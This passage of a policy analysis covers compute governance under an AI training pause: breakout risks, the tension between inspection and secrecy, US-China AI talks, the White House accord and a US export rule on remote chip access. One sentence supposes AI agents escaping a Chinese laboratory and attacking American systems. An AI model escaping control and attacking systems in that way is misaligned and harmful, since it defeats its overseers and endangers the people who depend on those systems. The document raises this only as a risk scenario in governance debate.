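| Hardware | Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
| Training limits | | Distributed training advances; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or inference scaling get around the limits |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can act autonomously |
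| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats aren't credible | Society comes to depend on AI; more countries become major AI powers | |

The ratings are Barnett's judgments, but the pattern makes sense, because a government can change its mind about inspections but can't undo the discovery of a better algorithm. Something reversible can still take a long time to change. A government might take years to accept inspectors or make a threat believable, and a breakout could be over in weeks.

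The developments also make each other more likely. If states refuse inspections, somebody is more likely to develop a dangerous model. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference on very small clusters, which states would be even more reluctant to allow. A war between the United States and China would make talks impossible and increase the military pressure to build stronger AI.

Barnett doubts that governments will get a clear warning before someone trains a dangerous model or before any of these losses, so he wants them to act early. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many.

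Barnett isn't asking for an immediate halt, though one could object that this reasoning would have justified one at any time in the past decade, since there was no clear threshold then either. His argument doesn't establish when a government should stop training. Besides tracking and monitoring, he recommends selling small customers cloud access instead of chips, keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept verification, and having the United States and China tell each other where their major data centers are.

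### Why more inspection can make agreement harder

Even telling a rival where the data centers are has a drawback. *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that more reliable checks on AI can also reveal more secrets, which gives governments a reason to refuse them.

Its precedent is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided useful evidence, but they would also have given spies access. Each government chose its number through a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, not a technical calculation. The two countries had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that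 needed intrusive inspections.

This conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so a country can let others count them without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may also learn trade secrets. AI data centers are somewhere in between. They are as conspicuous as silos, but one cluster might be used for serving customers, training models and intelligence work.

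An inspector who checks the size of training runs could learn which sites do military work, where a country's computing bottlenecks are, and how quickly it could mobilize its chips. That last fact is most of what a rival needs to estimate breakout time, so inspectors can't agree to ignore it. A rival could also use a register of data centers as a list of targets, so letting inspectors in becomes more dangerous as governments rely more on the threat of force to deter breaches.

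The article in War on the Rocks calls for "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected country check what leaves the site. A meter that reports only whether a site is training AI models would be a simple example. But better AI makes filtering harder, because a rival could use it to combine years of harmless-looking reports with satellite images and hiring records, and might draw conclusions in 2030 that nobody could draw today. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can work against a capable state.

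*The Closing Window* is more hopeful and cites the START nuclear treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive inspections despite deep distrust. The treaties show that rivals can agree to such inspections, but missiles are easier to monitor than data centers, and neither country was earning billions of dollars a year from its missiles.

A more modest agreement might only require each country to declare its large training runs. This would warn each country of what its rival was doing while letting both keep developing AI. The agreement makes sense for a country that thinks any lead will be temporary, but a leader that expects its lead to become permanent has much less reason to declare its runs.

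### What the United States and China have agreed

US-China talks on AI have so far been about risks and incidents. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Officials had already held a first round of talks that month during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

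United Daily News (聯合新聞網) gave November 27 as the date of the next round. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the agenda included common definitions of serious risks and rules on which incidents to report and how fast. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the countries to compare methods for testing models before release. Neither description of the agenda mentions chip inspections or limits on training.

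Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Trump said both leaders wanted reasonable safety rules. In Shenzhen he also opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

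Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An incident channel could still be useful under a pause. If agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American systems, Beijing could use the channel to explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. That might keep the United States from mistakenly restarting its own AI development in response.

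### The White House accord

In the United States, the government relies on voluntary promises. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and independent auditors. The Standard (2026) reported that he repeated his support for building data centers quickly at the same event. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good.

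Officials and companies met again on December 3 and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a board committee should aim to have met to review compliance. Hiring these auditors could be a first step toward giving inspectors the access they would need. But the accord doesn't limit training, require a register of chips or give foreign governments any assurance.

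Some proposals for a slowdown would also leave installed chips unrestricted. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build, with inspections modelled on those for nuclear sites. This would stop breakout times from getting shorter as the stock of chips grows, but it wouldn't lengthen them, because every existing cluster could keep training.

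### An export rule that reaches installed chips

Only one recent US measure, an export control, clearly applies to chips already in data centers. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access that targets companies that can't buy advanced American chips but rent them in other countries. It covers data centers anywhere in the world that give more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or some other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

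The rule can apply long after a sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center that starts renting its installed chips to such a customer needs a new licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. Exporters must also keep records of how data centers check who their customers are, which could later help inspectors work out who is using the chips.

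The rule's legal basis may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to say its export rules didn't cover providing computing power, and had asked Congress for a law extending them. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, which came out days before the Shenzhen meeting.

The rule controls who may use the chips but doesn't limit what they compute. An American company can rent the same machines for a training run of any size. A Chinese company can still use up to 750 H100-equivalents at a foreign data center without triggering the rule. In a year, those chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the MIRI ceiling.
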